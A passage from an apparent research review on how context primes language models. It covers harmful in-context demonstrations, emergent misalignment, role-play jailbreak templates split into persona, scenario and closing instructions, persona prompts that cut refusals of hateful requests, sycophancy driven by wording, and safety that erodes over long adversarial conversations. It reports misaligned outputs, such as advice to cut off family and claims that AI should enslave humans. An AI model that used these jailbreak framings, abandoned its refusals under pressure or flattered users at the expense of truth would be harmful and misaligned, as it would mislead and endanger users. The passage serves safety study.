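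There is a simpler possible explanation for dilution, which comes from a theory of how demonstrations add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each demonstration as evidence about which character the model should adopt. If *N* demonstrations all point to the same character, the log-odds that the model behaves like that character are

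*b* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>

where *b* is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further demonstration count for less. Take invented values of *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The probability is then 2% with no demonstrations, 12% with 4, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. Behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off. An experimenter who stopped at four demonstrations could easily mistake the flat start of this curve for resistance.

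Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so the model could not match the persona by repeating one word. With an added term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities on held-out data. Because this correlation is with averages, it is less informative about any single prompt.

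The exponent 1 − α comes from giving each demonstration one unit of evidence and multiplying the total by a discount of *N*<sup>−α</sup>. Suppose this discount depends on every demonstration in the context, including harmless ones that carry no evidence. The evidence from the harmful ones would then be proportional to *N<sub>h</sub>*(*N<sub>h</sub>* + *N<sub>b</sub>*)<sup>−α</sup>, which shrinks as harmless demonstrations are added, so dilution would occur without any inference about character.

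On that account, harmless demonstrations could only bring compliance back towards its starting rate. But with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations in random order, Llama complied with 15.8% of the harmful requests, less than half of its 33.8% rate with no demonstrations. The harmless demonstrations must have made refusal more likely. The cause could still be something other than character, since any harmless conversation might make a harmful request stand out, as the harmless question may have done in Jordan's study.

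### Recency

Dai and Patel also changed only the order of 64 demonstrations, 32 harmful and 32 harmless, so dose stayed constant while lag varied. Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, lower when the two kinds were alternated or shuffled, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. The difference between putting the harmful ones last and putting them first was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Compliance varied by no more than 2 points for GPT-OSS.

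For Llama, these figures imply a rate of about 41% with the harmful demonstrations last and 22% with them first. Its rate with no demonstrations lies between the two, so the order of the same 64 examples determined whether they made Llama more or less compliant.

The effect of order also depends on how many of the demonstrations are harmful. When 16 of the 64 were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if they came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders. When 48 were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often if the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than if the harmful ones came last (68.3%). With 48, some harmful demonstrations are close to the target in either order.

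Dai and Patel describe this as recency bias, meaning that later demonstrations have more influence. But moving the harmful demonstrations away from the target also moves harmless ones next to it. The drop could come from the harmful demonstrations losing influence, the harmless ones gaining it, or both. Replacing the harmless demonstrations with neutral text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

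Models that learn from examples in a prompt do not always favour the most recent ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on ordinary labelling tasks, reordering twelve demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right answer unchanged. But on half of the individual prompts, the preference shifted by more than one unit on a log scale, or a factor of about 2.7. A study that uses only one order could therefore find a large effect that disappears on average, while reporting only averages could hide large effects on individual prompts.

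### Training stages and copied formats

Dai and Patel used OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training to look for when harmless examples stop affecting harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, β<sub>2</sub> was +0.092, which means that 32 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, β<sub>2</sub> was −0.011 and no longer significant. It stayed near zero after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

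In the early version of OLMo, compliance seems to have been partly a general tendency, and preference training seems to have separated answering harmless requests from answering harmful ones. The evidence comes from one model family, and the preference data may matter more than the training method.

Dai and Patel tested format copying with a fixed string that was either a neutral label or a phrase of agreement. Llama's refusals still began with the string 86.9% of the time when it was the neutral label and 51.5% of the time when it was the phrase of agreement. Gemma began only 0.1% of its refusals with the phrase of agreement, but 52.1% of its compliant replies. When 25% of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama copied the neutral label at close to its maximum rate, but the same mixture without the label made it less compliant than it was with no demonstrations. Copying the format and copying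 the compliance are therefore separate effects, at least in Llama.

The added phrase also raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, made no difference in GPT-OSS, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Giving all primes the same opening words to keep them matched may still change the baseline, and in different directions for different models.

### Emergent misalignment

All of Dai and Patel's targets were harmful requests. If demonstrations change the model's character, they should also affect its answers to harmless questions on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations.

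The term comes from work on fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended illegal acts or argued that AI should enslave humans.

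Emergent misalignment differs from harmful compliance. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant.

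The fine-tuned models also gave misaligned answers more often when a question's layout more closely resembled that of the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that seem aligned on ordinary questions and misbehave only when a question contains cues from the training context.

### The same answers as demonstrations or documents

Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples in the context can produce emergent misalignment without any fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out a problem with how such experiments present the examples. The prompts put harmful answers in question-and-answer blocks and end with an empty slot for the next answer, so they expose the model to harmful text and also cue it to write more.

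Liu and colleagues separated the two by presenting the same eight harmful answers in different ways. In one condition, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, as a demonstration. In the other, the answers appeared without their questions, as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. Liu and colleagues call the first continuation framing because it presents earlier text as behaviour to continue rather than evidence to read.

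The answers gave risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each subject, Liu and colleagues drew ten non-overlapping sets of eight answers and put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro after each set. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

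| Subject of the eight answers | Shown as demonstrations | Shown as documents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6) |

The difference was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If the framing made no difference, ten results in the same direction would occur about twice in a thousand attempts. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few phrases and meeting people after the documents.

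Some of the 64 questions concern money or danger, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 35 unrelated to finance, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people. The differences were still 27 points for finance and 30 for sports. They also tried 35 new questions with four layouts, and all eight combinations of subject and layout gave differences of 51 to 68 points. Those questions came from a set designed to bring out bad traits, which may explain the higher rates.

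Human reviewers labelled 320 of the original replies without seeing which condition each came from. They found misalignment in 31.3% of replies after finance demonstrations and none after finance documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% after demonstrations and 1.3% after documents.

### Which part of the framing matters

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including their headings, whether they contain questions, and whether they end with an empty slot. Liu and colleagues therefore built a series of intermediate versions from one set of eight financial answers and collected 128 replies for each version.

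| Presentation of the answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

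The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself, though its labels may have discouraged imitation. Even a log of an assistant's own replies had little effect until it came with an instruction. The demonstrations contained no instruction, so the empty slot at the end probably acted as an implicit request to continue the pattern. An explicit request had a stronger effect and made documents more harmful than demonstrations.

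To test whether the instruction alone could cause misalignment, Liu and colleagues wrote safe versions of the documents, matched to within two words of the harmful ones in length. They presented each version with and without the instruction, then asked the 35 unrelated questions.

| Documents | Finance, no instruction | Finance, instruction | Sports, no instruction | Sports, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
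| Harmful | 0% | 54.3% | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this test, misalignment required both harmful content and the instruction. As with the consistency sentence in *History Anchors*, ordinary obedience could explain the pattern, because a model that obediently imitates advice does harm only when the advice is harmful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this.

However, obedience does not fully explain what the model imitated. The documents discussed investments and the questions did not, so something more general than financial advice must have carried over, such as a reckless attitude. A further condition supports this reading. With the full set of 64 questions, a plain description of a misaligned character, without any examples, led to misaligned replies 68.8% of the time for finance, compared with 66.4% for harmful documents with the instruction. For sports, the description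 was somewhat less effective, at 42.2% compared with 53.9% for the documents.

### Assistant replies and tool results

Liu and colleagues also presented the harmful answers either as the model's own earlier replies or as the output of a tool, using real multi-turn conversations instead of a transcript inside one message. The last user message either asked the new question alone or added an instruction to continue the earlier pattern. The effect of the role is

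Γ = (assistant with instruction − assistant without) − (tool with instruction − tool without)

where each term is a rate of misaligned replies. If the instruction works equally well on both kinds of text, Γ is zero. A positive Γ means that it works better on the assistant's own replies.

| Model and subject | Assistant, without / with | Tool, without / with | Γ in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
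| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% / 52.4% | 0% / 44.8% | 2.9 (−14.3 to 16.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% / 45.7% | 1.0% / 45.7% | 0 (−16.2 to 10.5) |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% / 35.2% | 0% / 1.0% | 34.3 (14.3 to 61.0) |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% / 19.0% | 0% / 1.9% | 17.1 (5.7 to 36.2) |

Gemini continued the pattern whichever role the text had. Grok continued it from its own supposed replies but almost never from tool results. The evidence for this difference in Grok is only suggestive, because neither result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues grouped the questions into only seven clusters for those tests, which limits what the tests can detect. Human reviewers also found many misaligned replies that the judge had missed, so the measured rates with an instruction are probably too low.

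In the columns without an instruction, eight harmful replies in the model's own history produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions less than 5% of the time. In Dai and Patel's experiment, harmful replies in the same position had large effects on three models. The two studies used different models, and Dai and Patel tested harmful requests like the demonstrated ones, whereas Liu and colleagues asked harmless questions about other subjects. Earlier harmful compliance may make similar compliance more likely without changing the model's general character.

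Retrieved documents gave a similar result. When Gemini treated them as evidence, 1.0% of its answers to financial questions and 2.6% of its answers about sports were unsafe. An instruction to follow the behaviour in the same documents raised these figures to 18.8% and 54.5%. On the broad set of questions, the finance documents had a much smaller effect, which was not significant after correction. In a separate test, user messages that pushed Gemini to continue harmful text led to misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of 105 replies in each of four conditions were misaligned.

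### Models and examples with little or no effect

The 30-point result comes from one susceptible model. Other models showed smaller differences between demonstrations and documents, or none. Some of these comparisons used false beliefs instead of harmful advice.

| Model | Content | Demonstrations | Documents | Replies per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
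| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

A model that gives no misaligned replies out of 32 could still have a true misalignment rate of up to about 9%. The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not one as small as Kimi's. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge, so it scored its own replies.

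Liu and colleagues also tested seven open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 8 to 128 examples. None was consistently more misaligned after demonstrations than after documents. Most misalignment rates were below 3%. The highest was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B after 128 sports demonstrations, close to the 7.7% after documents. Most of these models refused or became incoherent when the context was full of reckless advice, and incoherent replies did not count as misaligned.

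Not every kind of harmful example worked on Gemini either. Bad medical advice led to misaligned replies only 4.7% of the time. With financial examples, the rate was about 40% for two, four or eight examples, then fell to 27% for sixteen and 8% for sixty-four as refusals became more common. Anil and colleagues found the opposite trend for harmful compliance. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the decline could also reflect which examples they added.

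Results from harmless examples are also mixed. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether a few facts about a historical figure can lead a model to adopt that person's character. Their post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that in-context examples can be enough, but that the effect did not appear with three other datasets, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

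### How the controls compare with the priming design

Neither study meets the full checklist for a priming experiment, but each covers some of what the other leaves out.

| | Dai and Patel | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Separate collections for demonstrations and targets, with no measure of overlap | Identical answers in both framings |
| Shared topic | Harmless demonstrations include some on sensitive subjects | Unrelated questions analysed separately |
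| Format | Same layout for both kinds of demonstration, with copying measured separately | Layout changes with the framing, with intermediate versions to test it |
| Neutral baseline | No demonstrations | No context |
| Dose and lag | Varied separately | Dose varied with one set of answers; lag not varied |
| Analysis | Treats replies as independent | Allows for repeated questions and sets of answers |

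Liu and colleagues rule out shared words and shared topics as causes of the difference between demonstrations and documents, because both framings contain the same answers and the difference remains on unrelated questions. They do not rule out format, because an invitation to continue depends partly on format. However, a question-and-answer layout alone is not enough to produce the effect, which persists across four layouts.

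Dai and Patel present both harmful and harmless demonstrations as ordinary turns, which rules out a difference in layout. They also repeated the comparison between different shares of harmful demonstrations, using as the harmless ones either requests on sensitive subjects or rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure and roughly matched their length. The results held for every model except GPT-OSS, so style, length and a sensitive subject alone are unlikely explanations. But the harmful demonstrations may still share more words and topics with the harmful targets than any of the harmless versions do.

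A closer match would keep the harmful request the same and change only the reply, so that the assistant answers in one prime and refuses in the other. Dai and Patel's demonstrations included no refusals, so some of the effect they attribute to harmful compliance could come from reading harmful requests. Liu and colleagues compared harmful and safe content only in documents, which leaves a similar gap. Demonstrations with safe answers, in the same layout and with no instruction to continue, would provide the matched prime.

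## Roles, stories and wording as primes

A prime can work without showing any earlier behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' study, a plain description of a misaligned character changed Gemini's answers about as much as harmful documents with an instruction to imitate them. Researchers often call such context role framing, but the term covers a role assigned to the model, a story placed around the task, and the way a user words a claim. Each can be tested with a matched pair of prompts that differ only in that feature.

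| What changes | One version | The other version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role assigned to the model | "You are a nurse." | "You are a plumber." | Task and request |
| Story around the task | Investigating a disease outbreak | Investigating an IT fault | Stages and types of action |
| Wording of a user's claim | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | The choice and the favoured option |

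The first pair is invented. The second comes from Wang and colleagues' games. The third, in which a user is naming a cat, comes from Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). All three differ from the message roles of assistant and tool, which seemed to matter for Grok in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Assigned personas and the story of a task

Wang and colleagues compared the influence of a persona with that of a story. Agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played the three investigation games about an outbreak, an IT fault and a theft. Each game has four stages, and at every turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location.

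Each of the ten personas described a learning style, such as a preference for conversation or hands-on work, in about 80 words that stayed the same in every game. Each model played seven scenarios per game three times with each persona, making 1,890 sessions in total. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, leaving out moves, which make up the rest.

| Action | Outbreak | IT fault | Theft |
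|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

In all three models, reading was most common in the IT game, talking in the outbreak game and testing in the theft game. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the persona did. Among all four actions, the persona explained more than the story only for moving in Llama (25% of the variation versus 21%).

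These ratios depend on the choice of personas and stories. Ten learning styles may differ less from one another than an outbreak does from a theft, and a set of personas that included a ruthless character might have explained more. Personas also made a large difference within the outbreak game, where Llama's success rate ranged from 0% with some personas to 100% with others.

The personas did not produce the same behaviour in different stories. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each persona from its behaviour in one game, then tested it on another game. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer who tests a persona in one setting therefore learns little about its effect elsewhere.

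The story's effect does not seem to come from the names of the actions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs with meaningless codes, the share of talking in the outbreak game rose from 31% to 52%, and the share of reading in the IT game hardly changed. This check used only seven sessions per game. The researchers also told agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to one type, which usually raised that type's share, but the share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

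Wang and colleagues argue that a persona carries over better if its description names concrete actions. When they rewrote a sociable persona without words such as "conversation" and "discussion", its consistency score fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which they describe as a 95% drop. The score is the average correlation between a persona's behaviour in different games. But randomly shuffled persona labels gave scores above 0.33 about one time in twenty, so the original 0.22 was within the range of chance. The rewrite was also in dense academic prose, which may itself have made the persona harder to act on. A second persona's score fell from 0.86 to 0.37, although it had scored about zero with GPT-4o in the main experiment.

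None of the actions in these games is unsafe. *DeflectBench* (2026) gives some evidence about refusal, using requests for fallacious arguments about 80 claims under seven framings. Average refusal rates by claim ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Framing had a much larger effect, and presenting the request as coaching brought refusals close to zero in all four models. The requests are again imperfectly matched, because those for personal attacks name an opponent and the others don't.

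### The parts of a role-play prompt

Role-play prompts that lead models to answer harmful requests usually combine a role, a story and instructions. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided each of four role-play templates into a persona with its assignment, a scenario around the request, and a closing text that set out the task, the rules and the answer format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests from two public test sets, without changing the request or the wording of the parts they kept.

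The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful make up the rest.

| Parts included | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing text | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing text | 40.3% | 50.9% |
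| Scenario and closing text | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by only about 4 points, even though it included an assignment as well as a role. The closing instructions had the largest effect of any single part. Much of the effect attributed to role-play seems to come from the other parts of the prompt, or from their combination with the persona.

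The three parts had a larger effect together than their separate effects predict, even when the effects are measured in odds rather than percentage points. If each part multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by the same amount in combination as it did alone, all three together would give a rate of about 41%, but the actual rate was 80%. In *History Anchors*, by contrast, the data could not rule out that the history and the consistency sentence multiplied the odds in this way.

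Combining the persona with the scenario led to almost the same refusal rate as combining the scenario with the closing text, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the second combination. With the first, more of the replies neither refused nor gave any real help. Refusal rates alone would not have shown this difference.

With Qwen3-14B included, adding the closing text to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, adding the scenario to the closing text raised it by 38.4, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, so Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects assuming that every uncertain or ambiguous label was wrong in the least favourable direction. The two larger effects remained positive, at no less than 18 and 10 points, while the persona's effect could have been anywhere from −27 to +46. Such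 a consistent pattern of errors is unlikely, but the persona result is the least secure of the three.

Each harmful request had a benign counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. Chowdhury and colleagues used these to check what else changed when they reversed the scenario's effect by editing the models' internal activations just before the reply. With the closing text present and no persona, the edit reduced harmful compliance by 55 points in Llama and 72 in Gemma. It also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

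The extra refusals of benign requests come from the edit, not the role-play. The full templates made such refusals rarer, and for Gemma, on one of the test sets, they fell from 18.1% to less than 1%. But role-play also made some replies to benign requests harmful. When the two templates used for the editing tests were left unedited, with the scenario and closing text in place, the judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of these replies, depending on the model. Some of that content must have come from the template, because nobody had asked for it. If only harmful requests had been tested, all of it would have been counted as a failure to refuse. However, nobody independently checked the benign counterparts, and at least one was still harmful.

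### How a user words a claim

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's view at the expense of truth. An experimenter can measure how wording affects sycophancy by keeping the claim fixed and changing only how the user presents it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) did this in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, using 42,608 factual questions and 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The user suggested a correct or an incorrect answer in one of 21 ways, and the baseline prompt contained only the question.

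Average accuracy was 0.57 without a suggested answer. It fell to 0.28 when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" with a wrong answer in place of X. The next largest drop, 0.16, came from attributing the wrong answer to an expert.

Sycophancy probably explains only part of the first result. If the prompt says that "we" think the answer is X and then asks what "we" think, X is a correct reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. They also tested a version that kept "We think" but asked "What do you think the answer is?" That version, like every other wording they tested, lowered accuracy by at most 0.16, so changing "you" to "we" in the question must account for at least 0.13 of the 0.29 drop.

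Claims about authority made little difference. Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 among users who said they were experts in the subject, experts in another subject or not experts. The same was true of wordings that varied social pressure or the user's authority over the model. Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger effects because some of their questions were open to dispute.

Following a suggestion can also be sensible, because an expert's statement is evidence, particularly for a model that does not know the answer. On average across topics, the models accepted a correct suggestion for 53% of the questions they had first answered wrongly, and switched from a right answer to a wrong suggested one 20% of the time.

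Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, studied personal judgements, where the right answer is less clear. They gave nine open models the same situations with a neutral prompt and seven variants. One set of items contained statements with unsupported assumptions, and agreement counted as sycophantic. A second set contained posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and siding with the writer counted as sycophantic. They also tested two paraphrases of three of the cues on a subset of both sets. The table shows the change in sycophantic answers from the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

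| What the added sentence did | Statements: original / paraphrased | Posts: original / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for reassurance | +22.4 / +19.8 | +15.3 / +14.2 |
| Expressed distress | −0.8 / +1.4 | +5.2 / +6.1 |
| Asked for an independent judgement | −19.6 / −18.2 | −4.2 / −2.9 |

Asking for reassurance had a clear effect that persisted when the request was reworded. Expressing distress had almost no effect on the statements, and the direction of that effect changed with the paraphrase. Two of these cues are also close to instructions. A user who asks for reassurance has told the model what kind of answer they want, so the shift is partly instruction-following, though it is still undesirable if the model endorses an unsupported belief.

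### The wording of the neutral question

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the user asked a question or made a statement, how certain the user sounded, and whose view it was. Sycophancy was higher after statements than after questions, and increased as the user sounded more certain. Turning the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more reliably than an instruction not to be sycophantic.

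Parikh's results suggest that agreement does not simply rise with certainty. The study covers 106 models and 20 everyday decisions with no right answer, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. It tests both options of each decision so that a model's own preference cancels out. The table gives the average agreement rate for three ways of asking.

| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
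|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 21 to 30 points, and the first row's gap was positive in 103 of the 106 models. The two sentences differ by one word, which makes them one of the most closely matched pairs in this literature. They may still differ in meaning, because "maybe?" can change the question to whether Luna might be better, which is easier to accept. Parikh included "Should I go with Luna?" to limit this problem, and the gap was smallest for that question.

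The effect of "right?" on its own is much less stable because it depends on which neutral question is the baseline. On average, it lowered agreement by 7, 1 and 17 points in the three rows. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it raised agreement by 4 points against the first neutral question and by 29 against the second. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered agreement by 19 points against the first and by 51 against the third. As in Jordan's study, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a model. Comparing "right?" directly with "maybe?" avoids this problem.

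In the first row, newer models from most developers agreed less after "right?" than after the neutral question, while older ones tended to agree slightly more. This apparent progress against sycophancy did not extend to all wordings. Stating the preference as "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?". Its developers may have trained it on requests that resemble the "right?" form, but the experiment can't confirm this.

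### Controls for role prompts

Role prompts are harder to interpret than most of the primes described so far because they usually contain an instruction. "You are a nurse" tells the model to act as one, and longer descriptions often add motives or methods. Wang and colleagues' personas came with reminders at each stage, such as to start with conversations. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 personas for a game in which each player chooses to share or steal. One persona "refuses to exploit anyone" and another is always focused on profit. If the first shares more often than the second, the model may only be following the description.

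*PersonaHate* (2026) found that adding a persona to requests for hateful content lowered refusals from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Each condition had 3,400 requests. All three models are older ones, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the role from that of the rest of the persona description. The study also detected refusals by phrases such as "as an AI", which a model refusing in character might not use, so the true drop may be smaller.

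Extra conditions can separate these possibilities. In the invented conveyor-belt experiment, they might look like this:

| Text before the request | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No mention of a role | Nothing (the neutral baseline) |
| "A foreman wrote this rota." | The word and its associations |
| "You are a foreman." | An assigned role |
| "You are a foreman who likes green." | An irrelevant trait |
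| "You are a foreman who keeps the line moving." | A motive that affects the decision |

If the assistant restarts the belt more often only in the last condition, the motive causes the increase and the role alone is not enough. If the third-person mention has as much effect as the assigned role, the model did not need to adopt the role. The irrelevant trait tests whether any added description changes the answer. A different role of similar length, such as a librarian, would show whether the effect is specific to foremen.

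Several studies have used one or two of these controls. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares a bare role, "You are a Hispanic woman", with a third-person version, "Think of a Hispanic woman", and with an interview in which the person states their identity. The third-person version still asks the model to answer about that person, so it is more than a passing mention. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the user's role, using matched first- and third-person descriptions of a novice or a more experienced person. According to Seo and colleagues' summary, the first-person wording led to more sycophancy.

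*Principled Personas* (2025) added irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, to personas and found that they often made models, even the largest ones, worse at tasks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest drops were 30 percentage points. An experimenter who compared a detailed persona with no persona could easily mistake such a drop for an effect of the role.

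Experiments also need a control target unrelated to the prime, because testing only one kind of target would not reveal side effects. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can also change which colour of phone case the model chooses for them.

None of these control studies measured refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues' design could include the same controls with few changes. It could split the persona segment into a bare role and an assignment, and add versions with an irrelevant trait or a third-person mention.

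## How effects build up or fade over long conversations

Structural priming in people grows with repeated primes and can last through ten unrelated sentences. Short histories give some evidence on both points for safety-relevant behaviour in models. One unsafe past action was enough to change some models' choices, and harmful demonstrations usually had more effect when they came last. Longer conversations are harder to interpret because each new turn of pressure increases both the dose and the lag since earlier turns.

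### A hundred turns of pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested, which they call the shadow user, played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

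The table shows the share of replies labelled safe. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, each side wrote two versions of every message, producing a tree of 2,048 conversations. Each tree was run with ten random seeds. The longer conversations did not branch, and each model and request had 2,500 of them.

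| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came in the first five exchanges, when the average across the six rows fell by about 47 percentage points. It fell by another 19 points over the next 45 exchanges. The study used only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

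To check whether the shadow user had simply become more aggressive, Salmani and Lewis also had the classifier label its messages. These became safer overall. After depth 30 to 40, around half or more counted as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the assistant had been responding only to the latest message, its replies should have improved.

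Salmani and Lewis leave open whether accumulated context is the only cause. A user can pursue a harmful goal with a message that looks harmless on its own, such as "please continue". The number of turns, the user's repeated requests and the assistant's earlier concessions also increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Sustained pressure to agree

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied pressure to agree with something false. It used 100 questions that assume a false fact (for example, that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors) and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a mistaken user who challenged each answer for up to 25 turns, choosing from 24 tactics. A conversation ended if the tested model "collapsed", meaning it asserted the false belief as a general truth.

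| Model | False facts: by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures. But the figures are cumulative, so they would rise even if every turn carried the same risk. A better test of whether pressure builds up is to count how many of the conversations still going at a given point collapse next. The following table does this for the false facts, using the published totals.

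| Model | Turns 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

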